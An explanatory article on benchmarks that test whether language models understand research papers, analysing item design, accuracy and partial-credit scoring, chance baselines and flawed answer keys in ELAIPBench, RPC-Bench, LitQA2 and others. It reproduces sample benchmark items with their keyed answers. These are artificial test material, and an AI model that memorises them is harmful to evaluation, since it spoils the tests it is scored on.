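# Benchmarks that test whether language models can answer questions about research papers

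## What it means to test a model on a research paper

A research-paper benchmark is a fixed set of questions for measuring how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer from the content of scientific papers. The model receives a paper, or has to find one, and then answers a question about its methods, results or argument. The benchmark's makers settle the correct answers in advance, and the model's score is the share it gets right. Each question, together with its answer options, correct answer and any supporting evidence, is called an item. Researchers increasingly use language models to read and even review papers, so it matters in practice whether the models understand the text.

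ELAIPBench (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because its makers published both the questions and their instructions to the question writers. It has 403 multiple-choice questions on 137 papers about artificial intelligence, with 220 questions on natural language processing, 129 on machine learning and 54 on computer vision. The group, from Southeast University and Noah's Ark Lab, released the benchmark in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026. It is in English and covers only text. People wrote the questions and kept those that three smaller language models had failed. The best model in the group's own tests answered 39.95% correctly.

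### Grounded questions

A grounded question is one whose correct answer depends on the content of a particular paper, whatever else the reader knows. The last condition matters because language models learn a great deal in training, and only some of it will agree with the paper.

Suppose a paper describes an image classifier that its authors trained twice, first on half of a photo collection and then on all of it. A benchmark might contain the following item (the paper and its numbers are invented).

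What happened to the classifier's accuracy when the authors doubled the training data, and why?

- A. It rose, because the classifier learned from a wider range of photographs.
- B. It fell, because many of the added photographs carried wrong labels.
- C. It stayed the same, because the classifier was too small to benefit.
- D. It fell, because the authors cut the second training run short.

The results section gives an accuracy of 81% on half the collection, 74% on all of it, and 83% on all of it after the authors corrected the labels of the added photographs. According to a footnote, all runs had the same length, which rules out D. The answer is B, but no sentence in the paper states it, so the reader has to infer it from the drop in accuracy and the recovery after relabelling. Someone who hasn't read the paper would have good reason to pick A, because more training data usually helps,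 but A is wrong for this paper. Dai and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a similar item, in which one option may well be true but counts as wrong because the paper does not support it.

Many of the best-known science tests for language models do not tie their questions to a particular paper. GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% of them correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly after an average of more than half an hour on the open web. Humanity's Last Exam is larger and broader. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe its 2,500 questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Of these, 24% are multiple choice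 and the rest have short exact answers. Contributors had to write questions that a quick internet search would not settle. Both tests require reasoning as well as memory, but no single document determines the correct answer, and a new paper with a contrary result would not change it.

One way to see the difference is to compare a model's scores with and without access to outside text. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.5% with them, a gain of 5.5 points. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) contains a similar experiment on 91 questions from LitQA2, each of which depends on one recent biology paper. GPT-5.4 answered 17.6% correctly from memory, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with a specialised search of the life-science literature. The models and tools differ, so the exact gains aren't comparable, but those differences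 are unlikely to explain why one gain is about 5 points and the other more than 50. Claude Mythos 5 also scored 94.1% on the hardest 198 questions of GPQA, which don't require reading an unfamiliar paper. Anthropic planned to stop reporting that test because models' scores had little room left to rise.

Some benchmarks test whether a system can find papers, without asking it to answer questions about them. *LitSearch* (2024) uses questions a researcher might ask while surveying a field. Each question has one or more target papers in a large collection, and the system succeeds by returning them. Some of the questions come from passages in which one paper cites another, and authors wrote others about their own work. *LitTraceQA* (2026) combines the two tasks. A system has to find the papers, identify the table, figure or passage that holds the evidence, and then answer the question.

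### The parts of an item

Each multiple-choice item has a question and a set of options. The key is the option, or set of options, that the benchmark counts as correct. The other options are distractors, wrong answers written to look right. Many benchmarks also store an evidence excerpt, the passage that justifies the key. According to Hugging Face's *ELAIPBench Dataset* page, each ELAIPBench record contains an identifier for the paper, the question type, the question, the answer, the relevant passage and the full text of the paper.

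One ELAIPBench item comes from a paper on whether the Llama language models pass through English internally when they work in other languages. The question is why Llama relies on English less for Chinese than for Finnish when repeating words. According to the answer key, the model has more specialised tokens for Chinese. Tokens are the units in which models read text, each about three quarters of an English word. The first wrong option cites a larger Chinese training corpus and the second cites similarities between English and Finnish. A specialist could plausibly guess either. The third is weaker because it cites noise in the Chinese corpus that might push the model towards English. That would produce the opposite of what the question describes, so an attentive reader can rule it out without the paper.

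Dai and colleagues told their writers to build distractors from misleading phrasing and partial truths, which match some of the paper but are still wrong. They also required enough verbatim excerpts as evidence that an AI expert should be able to answer correctly from the excerpts alone. The excerpts are there so that people can check the answer key, and the model under test does not normally see them.

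### Three ways of supplying the text

A benchmark can give the model an excerpt, give it the whole paper, or leave it to search for the source. Influential datasets adopted these methods in roughly that order.

Many biomedical articles have a question as their title and answer it in the conclusion of the abstract. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) gives a model the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and asks for the answer. One item asks whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The remaining text gives rates of 16% for patients on statins and 33% for the others, and the correct answer is "yes". Two annotators with medical training labelled 1,000 such items "yes", "no" or "maybe", one with the conclusion and one without, and discussed the items they had labelled differently. A single human scored 78.0% and the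 best model at the time scored 68.1%.

When a model is given an excerpt, someone has already found the relevant text, so a wrong answer suggests that the model misinterpreted it. Removing the excerpt can turn the same questions into a search test. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses 500 PubMedQA items without their abstracts, so the system has to find evidence itself. This weakens the link between the answer key and the evidence, because the key still records what one abstract concluded, and the system may find other studies that disagree.

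QASPER introduced questions about whole papers. For *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) collected 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers in natural language processing. The question writers saw only the title and abstract and asked what they wanted to know next. Other practitioners then read the full paper, answered in a few words and marked the evidence. This kept the questions close to those of a real reader and prevented writers from borrowing the wording of passages they had not seen. It also meant that about a tenth of the questions had no answer in the paper. A third of a sample of 200 questions would have suited almost any paper in the field ("What datasets do they use?"), but their answers still depend on the paper.

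A model given a full paper must find the evidence as well as interpret it, and in QASPER more than half of the answers based on text alone drew on several paragraphs. ELAIPBench also supplies the full paper, which averages about 15,000 tokens per question. A variant adds retrieval, in which software selects passages or documents for the model to read instead of the full text or alongside it. Dai and colleagues split each paper into 512-token passages and gave the model the five that best matched the question, along with the full paper. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) extended QASPER's design to 6,211 questions on 494 papers in eight fields, using a language model instead of people to write the questions.

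In the third method, the model starts with only the question. LitQA, a set of 47 multiple-choice questions from 2023, used this method, and Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) expanded it to the 248 questions of LitQA2 in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. Each answer had to appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the scientific literature. Every question includes an option saying that there is insufficient information to answer. A wrong answer may mean that the system misread the right paper or never found it, so Skarlinski and colleagues also recorded recall, the share of questions for which the system cited the paper that the question writer had used. Their search system, PaperQA2, drew on an average of 14.5 papers per question.

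Allowing web search creates another problem, because the test itself may be online. In one round of quizzes, several human participants in the LitQA2 study scored above 90% on questions where earlier participants had averaged 66.3%. Skarlinski and colleagues found that data aggregators had copied the published questions, so an ordinary Google search returned the answers, and they discarded the affected results. When Anthropic runs Humanity's Last Exam with web access, it blocks a long list of web addresses.

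### How accuracy is computed

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so each question on ELAIPBench is worth about a quarter of a percentage point. Some ELAIPBench questions have several correct options, and the model gets credit only if it selects all of them and no others. An accuracy figure means little without knowing what a system could score without any understanding. Random guessing on questions with four options and one correct answer yields 25% on average. On PubMedQA, a program that always answers "yes" scores 55.2%, only 22.8 points below the human score of 78.0%.

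When a model may decline to answer, coverage is the share of questions it attempts, and precision is the share of those attempts that are correct. Accuracy equals coverage times precision. In the experiment with GPT-5.4 and web search, 92.3% coverage and 76.2% precision gave the accuracy of 70.3%. Which system ranks higher can depend on the measure used. On LitQA2, PaperQA2 had a precision of 85.2%, against 73.8% for people with or studying for doctorates, and it was called superhuman at the task on that basis. Their accuracy was about the same, at 66.0% for PaperQA2 and 67.7% for the people. Declining when unsure helps keep precision high, and PaperQA2 chose "insufficient information" in about a fifth of its answers.

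### Why later designers chose multiple choice

QASPER's answers are free text, which is hard to mark automatically. Dasigi and colleagues used a score called F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. If P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "no improvement over baseline", the answer "improvement over baseline" has P = 1 and R = 0.75, so it gets an F1 of 0.86 even though it means the opposite. The answer "accuracy stayed flat" is correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

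Real answers are rarely this extreme, but the problem still appears in the human results. When Dasigi and colleagues scored their annotators against one another, the average F1 was 60.9 out of 100. They considered this a lower bound on human performance, partly because each person's answer was compared with fewer reference answers than a model's would be. Some of the shortfall was real error, since about a quarter of the answers in a sample they checked by hand were incorrect, but F1 does not distinguish such errors from differences in wording.

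ROUGE, a family of overlap scores devised for judging summaries, has the same weakness. Dai and colleagues used multiple choice throughout, partly because they found that such scores do not reliably measure fine detail or key technical knowledge. Marking a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing letters. FutureHouse gave a related reason when it announced *LAB-Bench*, a collection of biology tests that includes LitQA2, saying that it did not trust language models to grade written answers in most of the categories. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) still uses overlap scores, with F1 for QASPER and a version of ROUGE for QASA, a similar set of questions on AI papers.

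Exact marking follows the answer key even where the key is wrong. The question writer, rather than the marker, decides what counts as right, and does so once for every model. FutureHouse acknowledged another weakness of multiple-choice tests, that models can score above chance by eliminating unlikely distractors and guessing among the rest. It recommended checking multiple-choice results by having people grade answers in an open format. The LitQA2 experiment with GPT-5.4 removed the options, but another language model, GPT-4o, decided whether each written answer matched the key.

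## Question types, from finding a fact to explaining a result

Questions about the same paper can require very different things of a reader. In the invented image-classifier paper discussed earlier, accuracy was 81% on half of the photographs, 74% on all of them and 83% after relabelling, and a footnote gives the same length for all runs.

| Task | Question about the classifier paper | What the reader has to do |
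|---|---|---|
| Find a stated fact | What was the accuracy on half of the photographs? | Locate the figure of 81% |
| Compare numbers | Which of the three runs was the most accurate? | Find three figures and rank them |
| Combine passages | Could a shorter run explain the fall to 74%? | Connect the results with the footnote |
| Explain a method | How did the authors check whether wrong labels were to blame? | Describe the relabelling and the third run |
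| Give the reason for a result | Why did accuracy fall with more data? | Infer the cause from the fall and the recovery |
| Judge a claim | True or false: the added photographs were useless for training | Notice that 83% is higher than 81% |
| Reject a false premise | Why did the authors cut the second run short? | Notice that they did not |

The boundaries between these tasks depend on the paper as well as the question. If the authors had written that accuracy fell because of wrong labels, answering the question about the reason would only require finding that sentence. The last question in the table also begins with "why", and only the footnote shows that it has no answer. Judging a claim is more an answer format than a separate skill, since almost any question can be rewritten as a statement to mark true or false.

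### RPC-Bench

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions about computer-science papers into nine categories. The questions come from OpenReview, a website that publishes expert reviewers' comments on submitted papers along with the authors' replies. For example, if a reviewer complains that a paper lacks a comparison with other methods, the complaint becomes a question and the authors' reply becomes the reference answer.

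GPT-4o split each exchange into single comments and replies. GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 each rewrote every pair as a question and answer and assigned it a category. GLM-4-Plus then removed pairs about typing errors, outside material or promises of future work. For the validation and test sets, annotators chose the better of the two versions or wrote their own. They wrote 66% of the answers and 19% of the questions in these sets. The full collection has about 61,300 questions on 4,150 papers, and people checked 15,682 of the questions. The test set has 2,787 questions on 200 papers from 2024.

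| Category | Label | Share | Example, in simplified form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept understanding | what | 4.27% | What is "cross-LoRA attention"? |
| Method disambiguation | what | 8.91% | How do two models' positional embeddings differ? |
| Method mechanics | how | 9.91% | How do the authors normalise classification accuracy? |
| Motivation analysis | why | 6.29% | Why did the authors not test the method on database queries? |
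| Method comparison | none | 11.75% | How does the method differ from earlier retrieval methods? |
| Experimental exposition | what | 13.07% | What happens without a weight threshold? |
| Experimental setup | how | 6.77% | Can the search start from an existing success measure? |
| Experimental analysis | why | 14.08% | What are the main errors, and how do they appear in predictions? |
| Claim verification | true or false | 24.95% | Is the automated method significantly better than human designers? |

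Chen and colleagues measured how consistently people applied the categories using Cohen's kappa, κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of items on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.72 between trained annotators and 0.78 between the reviewers who checked their work. For decisions about whether to keep a question, it was 0.81 between annotators and 0.85 between reviewers. If both annotators used the categories in the proportions shown in the table, they would agree on about 14% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.72 would correspond to agreement on about 76%.

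Some of the examples suggest why. The question about positional embeddings begins with "how" and compares two methods, but its label is "what". The question about the main errors asks "what" and "how", but its label is "why". The motivation example is harder still. In full, it asks why the RAFT paper did not test its method, which trains models to answer from retrieved documents, on database queries or on questions that need reasoning. According to the reference answer, both were outside the paper's scope. GPT-5 replied that the paper did test reasoning, using HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. If GPT-5 was right, half of the question's premise is false, and an answer that corrects it will not match the reference answer.

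#### Correct, complete and concise

Two language models mark each written answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, completeness and conciseness. They get the paper's title and abstract and the reference answer, but not the full text. Chen and colleagues combine correctness C and completeness M in a harmonic mean, F = 2CM / (C + M). They then multiply F by conciseness, as a fraction of its maximum, and call the result informativeness. GPT-5 did best of the 28 systems they tested. On a scale of 0 to 100, it scored 69.10 for correctness and 67.33 for completeness, so F was 68.20. Its conciseness score of 54.93 reduced the final score to 68.20 × 0.5493 = 37.46.

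The lower figure depends partly on conciseness, so it is not the share of questions that GPT-5 got right. A perfectly correct and complete answer with the same conciseness would score only 54.93. GPT-5's answers averaged 1,717 characters, about twice the length of the reference answers, though the instructions allowed 3,000. A model can also learn to write shorter answers that are no more accurate. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on their training set, its conciseness rose from 41.56 to 77.07 and its informativeness from 13.60 to 24.98, while F slipped from 32.72 to 32.41. For judging comprehension, 68.2 is the more useful number.

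That number still depends on the judges. In a check on 300 questions, the judges ranked whole systems much as people did, with correlations above 0.91. On individual pairs of answers, their agreement with people was only about 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Chen and colleagues used the two judges that agreed best with people, which by their figures were Gemini 3 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 was one of the judges of its own answers.

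The reference answers are another source of error. One, about the effect of removing a weight threshold, gives an average decrease of 1.2% in a sentence about the three tasks whose scores fell most. According to GPT-5's answer, those tasks fell by 15.2, 4.6 and 7.3 points, and the average over all tasks fell by 1.2 points. Judges without the paper cannot check which answer is right.

Claim verification can be scored without a judge because the model has to reply "True" or "False". Some errors were still formatting errors, such as Claude 4's reply "FalseTrue". In written answers, models did better on questions about concepts or clarifying methods than on questions about explaining experimental results.

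#### Page images instead of text

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with images of the pages in place of the text. F fell for every system they compared:

| Model | Text | Page images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.20 | 57.07 | 11.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 60.79 | 46.95 | 13.84 |
| Claude 4 | 58.48 | 53.74 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3 | 56.26 | 20.16 | 36.10 |

They attribute the loss to the models' heavy compression of images. However, the image runs included only the first 15 pages of each paper, while the text runs included as much of the paper as the model could take. Some reference answers rely on appendices, which may come after page 15. When asked about the weight threshold, GPT-5 gave detailed figures from the text, but from the images it replied that the paper did not study such a threshold. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5 misread the pages or the relevant page was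 missing.

### QASA and ResearchQA

QASA, from 2023, is much smaller than RPC-Bench, with 1,798 questions on 113 papers, according to Chen and colleagues. QASPER's question writers saw only the title and abstract, but the practitioners who wrote QASA's questions had the full paper, so they could ask about a detail of the method or an odd result that the abstract leaves out.

ResearchQA comes from a company, Khoj Inc., and its test runs every question through Open Paper, an application for asking questions about papers. Imran and Solanky divide the questions into four types:

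- Lookup questions have their answer in a single passage, such as the size of a sample.
- Comprehension questions ask for a synthesis, such as the authors' criticism of earlier work.
- Multi-hop questions require evidence from at least two distant sections.
- False-premise questions ask about something the paper does not contain, such as the placebo group in a study that had none.

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the questions, the expected answers and the evidence, and no outside expert has validated a sample. A question counts as multi-hop if Gemini generated it as multi-hop and attached passages from two sections. Nobody systematically checked whether one passage would have been enough to answer the question.

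Imran and Solanky tested eight models on 100 of the questions. On lookup questions, every model averaged at least 4.83 out of 5 for factual accuracy. On multi-hop questions, the models cited between 54% and 96% of the sections that Gemini had listed as necessary. This fits the idea that combining passages is harder than finding one, although citing a section is only indirect evidence that a model reasoned from it. A Gemini model also scored the factual accuracy of all eight models' answers, including Gemini's own.

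On false-premise questions, the models' scores ranged from 0.478 to 0.870. All the published scores are multiples of 1/23 after rounding, which suggests that the sample had 23 such questions and that the top two scores, 0.870 and 0.783, differ by two questions. The scoring rule is lenient because a model gets full credit if it refuses to answer or if every passage it quotes occurs in the paper. A model could therefore accept the false premise, quote genuine but irrelevant sentences, and pass. An earlier rule accepted only quotations from a fixed list, and Imran and Solanky found that it marked many correct refusals as wrong. Replacing it raised scores by about 65 points with no change in the models' answers.

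### Checking ELAIPBench's sample items

Dai and colleagues told their question writers that simple keyword matching or direct retrieval must not be enough to find the answer, which should require reasoning, summarising or combining information. They did not sort the questions by content. Their appendix contains six sample items, and comparing three of them with the source papers shows how hard such a rule is to enforce.

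#### A number in a table

The first item, from ELAIPBench, is based on *Exploring the Impact of Table-to-Text Methods on Augmenting LLM-based Question Answering* (Min, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which compares four ways to turn tables into ordinary text before a language model uses them. The methods were tested on several models, including four sizes of OPT, a model family from Meta. The task is to identify which OPT model was most sensitive to the choice of method when GPT-4 marked the answers.

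One row of figures in the paper gives the gap between the best and worst method for each model, as a percentage of the maximum mark. The values are 16.60% for OPT-1.3B, 10.60% for OPT-2.7B, 9.20% for OPT-6.7B and 12.20% for OPT-13B, so the answer key, OPT-1.3B, is correct. A reader has to recognise that "sensitive" means a large gap, choose the right row and pick the largest of four numbers. The main trap is a similar row for human marks, which would lead to the answer OPT-6.7B. The question requires slightly more than keyword matching, but it is much closer to a table lookup than to the reasoning the rule describes.

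Three small models still failed the question, as the filter required for every item. The format may have contributed, because the annotation platform converted papers from PDF to plain text, which can separate the numbers in a wide table from their headings.

#### One best approach with two correct answers

Another item asks which approach "most effectively" reduces the harm done by faulty retrieval. The wording calls for one answer, but the key has two, B and D. The source is Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, who propose a method with three steps:

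1. The model writes passages from its own memory.
2. It combines them with the retrieved passages, keeps track of where each came from, identifies conflicts and removes irrelevant material.
3. It proposes an answer for each group of consistent passages and selects the most reliable one.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) gives the same account of the method. Option B matches this account because it describes combining the model's knowledge with retrieved information and resolving conflicts with attention to the source. In option D, the model first generates answers from memory and then uses the documents "merely as a validation layer", without integrating conflicting information. This contradicts both the method's second step and option B. Option D's opening resembles the first step, so it looks like a well-made distractor that was included in the answer key.

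A model that chooses only B, the option the paper supports, gets no credit. Models are instructed to expect two or three correct options on multi-answer questions, so a model could also match the answer key by pairing B with the least implausible other option.

#### A cause that the paper only suggests

The third item is the earlier question about why Llama relies on English less for Chinese than for Finnish. The answer marked correct, option B, is that the model has more specialised tokens for Chinese. The question is about Llama 1, but Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* and did not test Finnish. They examined, after each internal layer, which word the model would produce if its processing stopped there. In most cases the English word became likely first and the word in the target language later. But when the model repeated Chinese words,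 the Chinese word became likely as early as the English one.

Wendler and colleagues wrote that this "might be due to tokenization". They had deliberately chosen Chinese words that are each a single token, but only 55% of their French words, 43% of their German words and 13% of their Russian words were single tokens. These figures describe only their word lists, so they don't show how many Chinese tokens the model has compared with other languages.

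Another experiment counts against the explanation. Only 1 of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet in the repetition task the results for Estonian were closer to those for Chinese than any other language's were. Estonian is also closely related to Finnish, so the nearest evidence in the paper goes against the item's premise too. Option B is still the closest of the four to what Wendler and colleagues suggested, so a careful reader might choose it. But the item presents a tentative explanation as an established cause, and the paper does not contain the comparison in question.

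Before an item entered the benchmark, a second annotator had to reach the keyed answer from the evidence excerpts. This check missed the problems with the Astute RAG and Llama items. Three items are far too few to estimate an error rate for all 403, but Dai and colleagues presented the three as representative.

### Why a label does not reveal how a model answered

A question's category describes what the question asks for, not what a particular model did to answer it. RPC-Bench labels the question about normalising accuracy as a "how" question about the workings of a method. The paper in question says almost explicitly that its authors normalise over the given answer options. MemoRAG, a retrieval system with a low overall score, returned nearly the same sentence, so for that system explaining the method amounted to finding a fact.

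In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a model may often be able to answer a question about the reason for a result by finding an explanation stated in the paper. Chen and colleagues checked that each answer is explicitly available in the final version, which authors often revise in response to reviewers. A reviewer may have asked for the reason because the submitted version left it out, and the authors may then have added it.

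Multiple-choice options can also change the task. In one ELAIPBench question, the reader must choose the most accurate summary of a paper's dataset construction, model evaluation and discussion of limitations. The option marked correct covers only image filtering, so the task becomes checking a few details and finding errors in the other options.

Another item concerns two hypotheses about why attempts to remove the effects of poisoned training data fail, and how the authors tested them. A reader could work out the answer without the paper, although the question appears to require connecting a theory with several experiments. One hypothesis is called "Orthogonal Subspace", and option B supports it with a cosine similarity close to 1, which means that two directions are nearly parallel. Orthogonal directions are at right angles and have a cosine of 0, so anyone who knows the term can reject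 B. Option D claims that any repair using only good data will ultimately be futile, and an experienced test-taker would distrust such a sweeping claim. That leaves A and C, which are the correct answers.

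## Single answers, multiple answers and the position of the correct option

Of ELAIPBench's 403 questions, 88 are single-answer questions, with exactly one correct option out of four, and 315 are multi-answer questions, with two or three. A model gets no credit for picking only some of the correct options, such as one of the two in the item about poisoned training data. Guessing and partial knowledge therefore produce different scores in the two formats, so a score of 40% in one is not equivalent to 40% in the other.

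### What guessing earns

The chance baseline is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions with one correct answer. On a multi-answer question, a guess must match the full set of correct options. Four options form six pairs and four triples, so a guesser who knows that two or three options are correct has 10 sets to choose from and succeeds 10% of the time. ELAIPBench includes this information in its instructions to models. Without it, a guesser would have to choose from all 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty sets, and the baseline would be 6.7%.

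Across all of ELAIPBench, guessing would give an average of 88 × 0.25 + 315 × 0.10 = 53.5 correct answers, or 13.3%. The best model scored 39.95%, which is three times the guessing score but only 1.6 times the 25% that readers tend to assume for a four-option test.

If every multi-answer question has two or three correct options, a guesser gains nothing by always choosing pairs or always choosing triples. Dai and colleagues report that 26.45% of the correct options are at A, 26.10% at B, 24.20% at C and 23.25% at D. Under the same assumption, the only total that fits these percentages is 843, with 223 at A, 220 at B, 204 at C and 196 at D. The single-answer questions account for 88 of these, which leaves 755 for the 315 multi-answer questions, so 190 of those questions must have two correct options and 125 must have three. Random pairs would succeed on about 32 questions (190 ÷ 6) and random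 triples on about 31 (125 ÷ 4). Both are about 10% of the 315, the same rate as choosing at random from all ten pairs and triples.

### Partial knowledge under exact-match scoring

ELAIPBench uses an all-or-nothing rule called exact-match scoring. If a reader judges each of four statements correctly 80% of the time, and the judgments are independent, the reader gets all four right with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

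The same reader, knowing just as much, scores 21 points higher on single-answer questions than on multi-answer ones. The correct option looks true 80% of the time, and the reader then chooses it 74% of the time, guessing when a distractor also looks true. When no option looks true, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The total is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.8³ × 0.25, or about 62%.

Errors tend to occur together, since someone who misreads a table may get two statements wrong. For a reader who is right 80% of the time on single statements, this raises the chance of judging four statements correctly above the 41% expected if the judgments were independent.

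Knowing the number of correct options also helps, because it lets a reader notice mistakes. If two options are correct, the independent reader makes at least one error on 59% of questions. A reader who knows that exactly two are correct would notice a mistake on 82% of those questions, because they would have marked too many or too few options. A reader who knows only that two or three are correct would notice a mistake on 46%.

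### Partial credit

Other scoring rules reward incomplete answers. One of the simplest gives half credit to an answer that misses a correct option but includes no wrong one. Others use precision, here the share of the chosen options that are correct, or recall, the share of the correct options that the model chose. The Jaccard index combines the two kinds of error by dividing the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that are in the answer, the key or both. If the key is A and C, the rules give these scores:

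| Answer | Exact match | Half credit | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Partial credit makes it easier to earn points without knowing anything. A program that selected all four options on every multi-answer question in ELAIPBench would average 60% on the Jaccard index. Under the half-credit rule, choosing one option at random would earn 30%. Both strategies score zero under exact match. A benchmark that gives partial credit therefore needs its own chance baseline, calculated for the best strategy that ignores the question and not just for randomly chosen sets of options.

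Partial credit shows what kind of mistake a model makes. *SPM-Bench* (2026), a test on scanning probe microscopy, reports two partial-credit scores beside exact match because exact match treats a nearly complete answer like an entirely wrong one. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial skill, also tried giving half credit for partly complete answers, and every model's score rose clearly. Half credit cannot lower a score, so some rise was inevitable, but a large rise means that many of the failed answers were incomplete.

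### SATA-Bench and the missing options

The largest set of results on this problem comes from select-all-that-apply questions. In *SATA-BENCH* (2025), Xu, Cui and colleagues at Amazon assembled 1,604 of them from existing datasets on reading comprehension, news, company events, toxic language, law and biomedicine. The biomedical part is the closest to a research-paper benchmark. It pairs texts from PubMed, a database of medical articles, with 15 subject headings, of which five or six usually apply. In most areas the wrong options are labels drawn at random, so they are probably less deceptive than wrong options written by a specialist. Human annotators checked the answer keys.

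Xu and colleagues tested 27 models, the newest from April 2025, and told them that each question had at least two correct answers. They also paid non-experts to answer the questions.

| | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index | Options chosen, compared with the key | Right number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.77% | 87.50% | 81.22% | 73.91% | 0.39 too few | 46.12% |
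| GPT-4.1 | 40.49% | 85.52% | 85.66% | 75.23% | 0.04 too few | 45.52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.94% | 89.56% | 60.64% | 55.59% | 1.12 too few | 22.12% |
| Non-experts | 17.93% | 60.62% | 54.44% | 45.02% | 0.60 too few | 34.12% |

Llama 3.1 70B and the non-experts have almost the same exact-match score, but for different reasons. About nine in ten of the options Llama chose were correct, and it failed mainly by leaving out other correct options. The non-experts often chose wrong options as well. The scoring rule also affects which model comes first. OpenAI's o3 is first on exact match but fourth on the Jaccard index, behind GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and GPT-4.

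Xu and colleagues conclude that nearly all models choose too few options, and suggest that this comes from training and testing on questions with one answer. The strongest models also sometimes choose too many. GPT-4.1 chose the right number of options on fewer than half of the questions, but its average was almost exactly right because it chose too many about as much as too few.

Xu and colleagues tested how three models' scores changed when the prompt stated how many options were correct. The average exact-match score rose from 33.00% to 53.95% when the prompt gave the number for each question, but fell to 27.33% when it gave only the average number for the whole benchmark. They also split each question into several single-answer questions, one for each correct option, and gave credit only if the model got all of them right, which raised the score from 33.00% to 45.53%. They infer that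 models can often recognise the individual answers but don't know how many there are.

The inference is reasonable, but stating the number of correct options also makes the task easier for a reader who is unsure of the content. On a question with nine options, "at least two" allows 502 answers, while "exactly three" allows 84. Some of the 21-point gain would come from models rejecting a wrong answer because it had the wrong number of options and trying again, like the reader with 80% accuracy above.

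Models also chose some letters too rarely. Gemini 2.5, one of the least affected, found correct options labelled M at a rate 6.3 points below its rate for all correct options. Xu and colleagues treat this as a bias against the letter, but allow that the option's position in the list could be responsible. The gap may also partly reflect harder questions, because only questions with at least 13 options have an M, and most of those are about law or biomedicine.

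### Single-answer and multi-answer scores on ELAIPBench

All of this suggests that multi-answer questions should be harder. Dai and colleagues report that they are, writing that the accuracy of language models "drops significantly" on them. Their own results for models that answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, mostly show the opposite:

| Model | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Difference in points |
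|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.18% | 37.46% | −5.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.86% | 38.73% | +14.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.41% | 38.41% | +10.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.82% | 39.37% | +7.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.95% | 41.90% | +8.95 |
| GPT-4o | 22.73% | 41.59% | +18.86 |
| GPT-5 | 31.82% | 40.63% | +8.81 |

Six of the seven models scored higher on multi-answer questions. GPT-4o's multi-answer score is four times the 10% expected from random guessing, but its single-answer score is slightly below the 25% expected. There are only 88 single-answer questions, so each is worth 1.1 points, and a difference like Llama's could easily be luck, but GPT-4o's gap of almost 19 points is too large to be luck.

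The statement by Dai and colleagues does fit the models that reason at length before answering, since five of those seven scored lower on multi-answer questions. It also fits the human readers, who scored 56.82% on single-answer questions and 45.71% on multi-answer ones, much as partial knowledge would predict.

The odd result may be due to the filter, which kept a question only if three small models all failed it. If all three had guessed at random, they would all have failed a single-answer question 42% of the time (0.75³) and a multi-answer question 73% of the time (0.9³). A single-answer question was therefore more likely to be kept if one of its distractors misled the models. GPT-4o-mini was one of the three, and the larger GPT-4o may choose the same distractors. Llama, the only exception in the table, had no related model among the three. But neither did DeepSeek-V3, which still did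 better on multi-answer questions, so the filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### "All of the above" and "none of the above"

Some options refer to the other options, which changes what a reader has to know. The ELAIPBench question about the best summary of a paper, discussed earlier, has "All of the above" as option D, and the key is B. A reader who finds an error in A can also reject D, which leaves a 50% chance of guessing correctly between B and C. Conversely, if a reader of a single-answer question is sure that two of the other options are true, "All of the above" must be the answer, even if the reader hasn't checked the third. In a multi-answer question, a reader who thinks that everything is true could select either D alone or all four letters, and exact-match scoring would accept only one of these.

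"None of the above" has a different weakness, which is that a reader can choose it correctly while believing something false. If a paper used a 785-nanometre laser and the options include neither 785 nor 900, someone who wrongly remembers 900 will still pick "None of the above" and get full credit.

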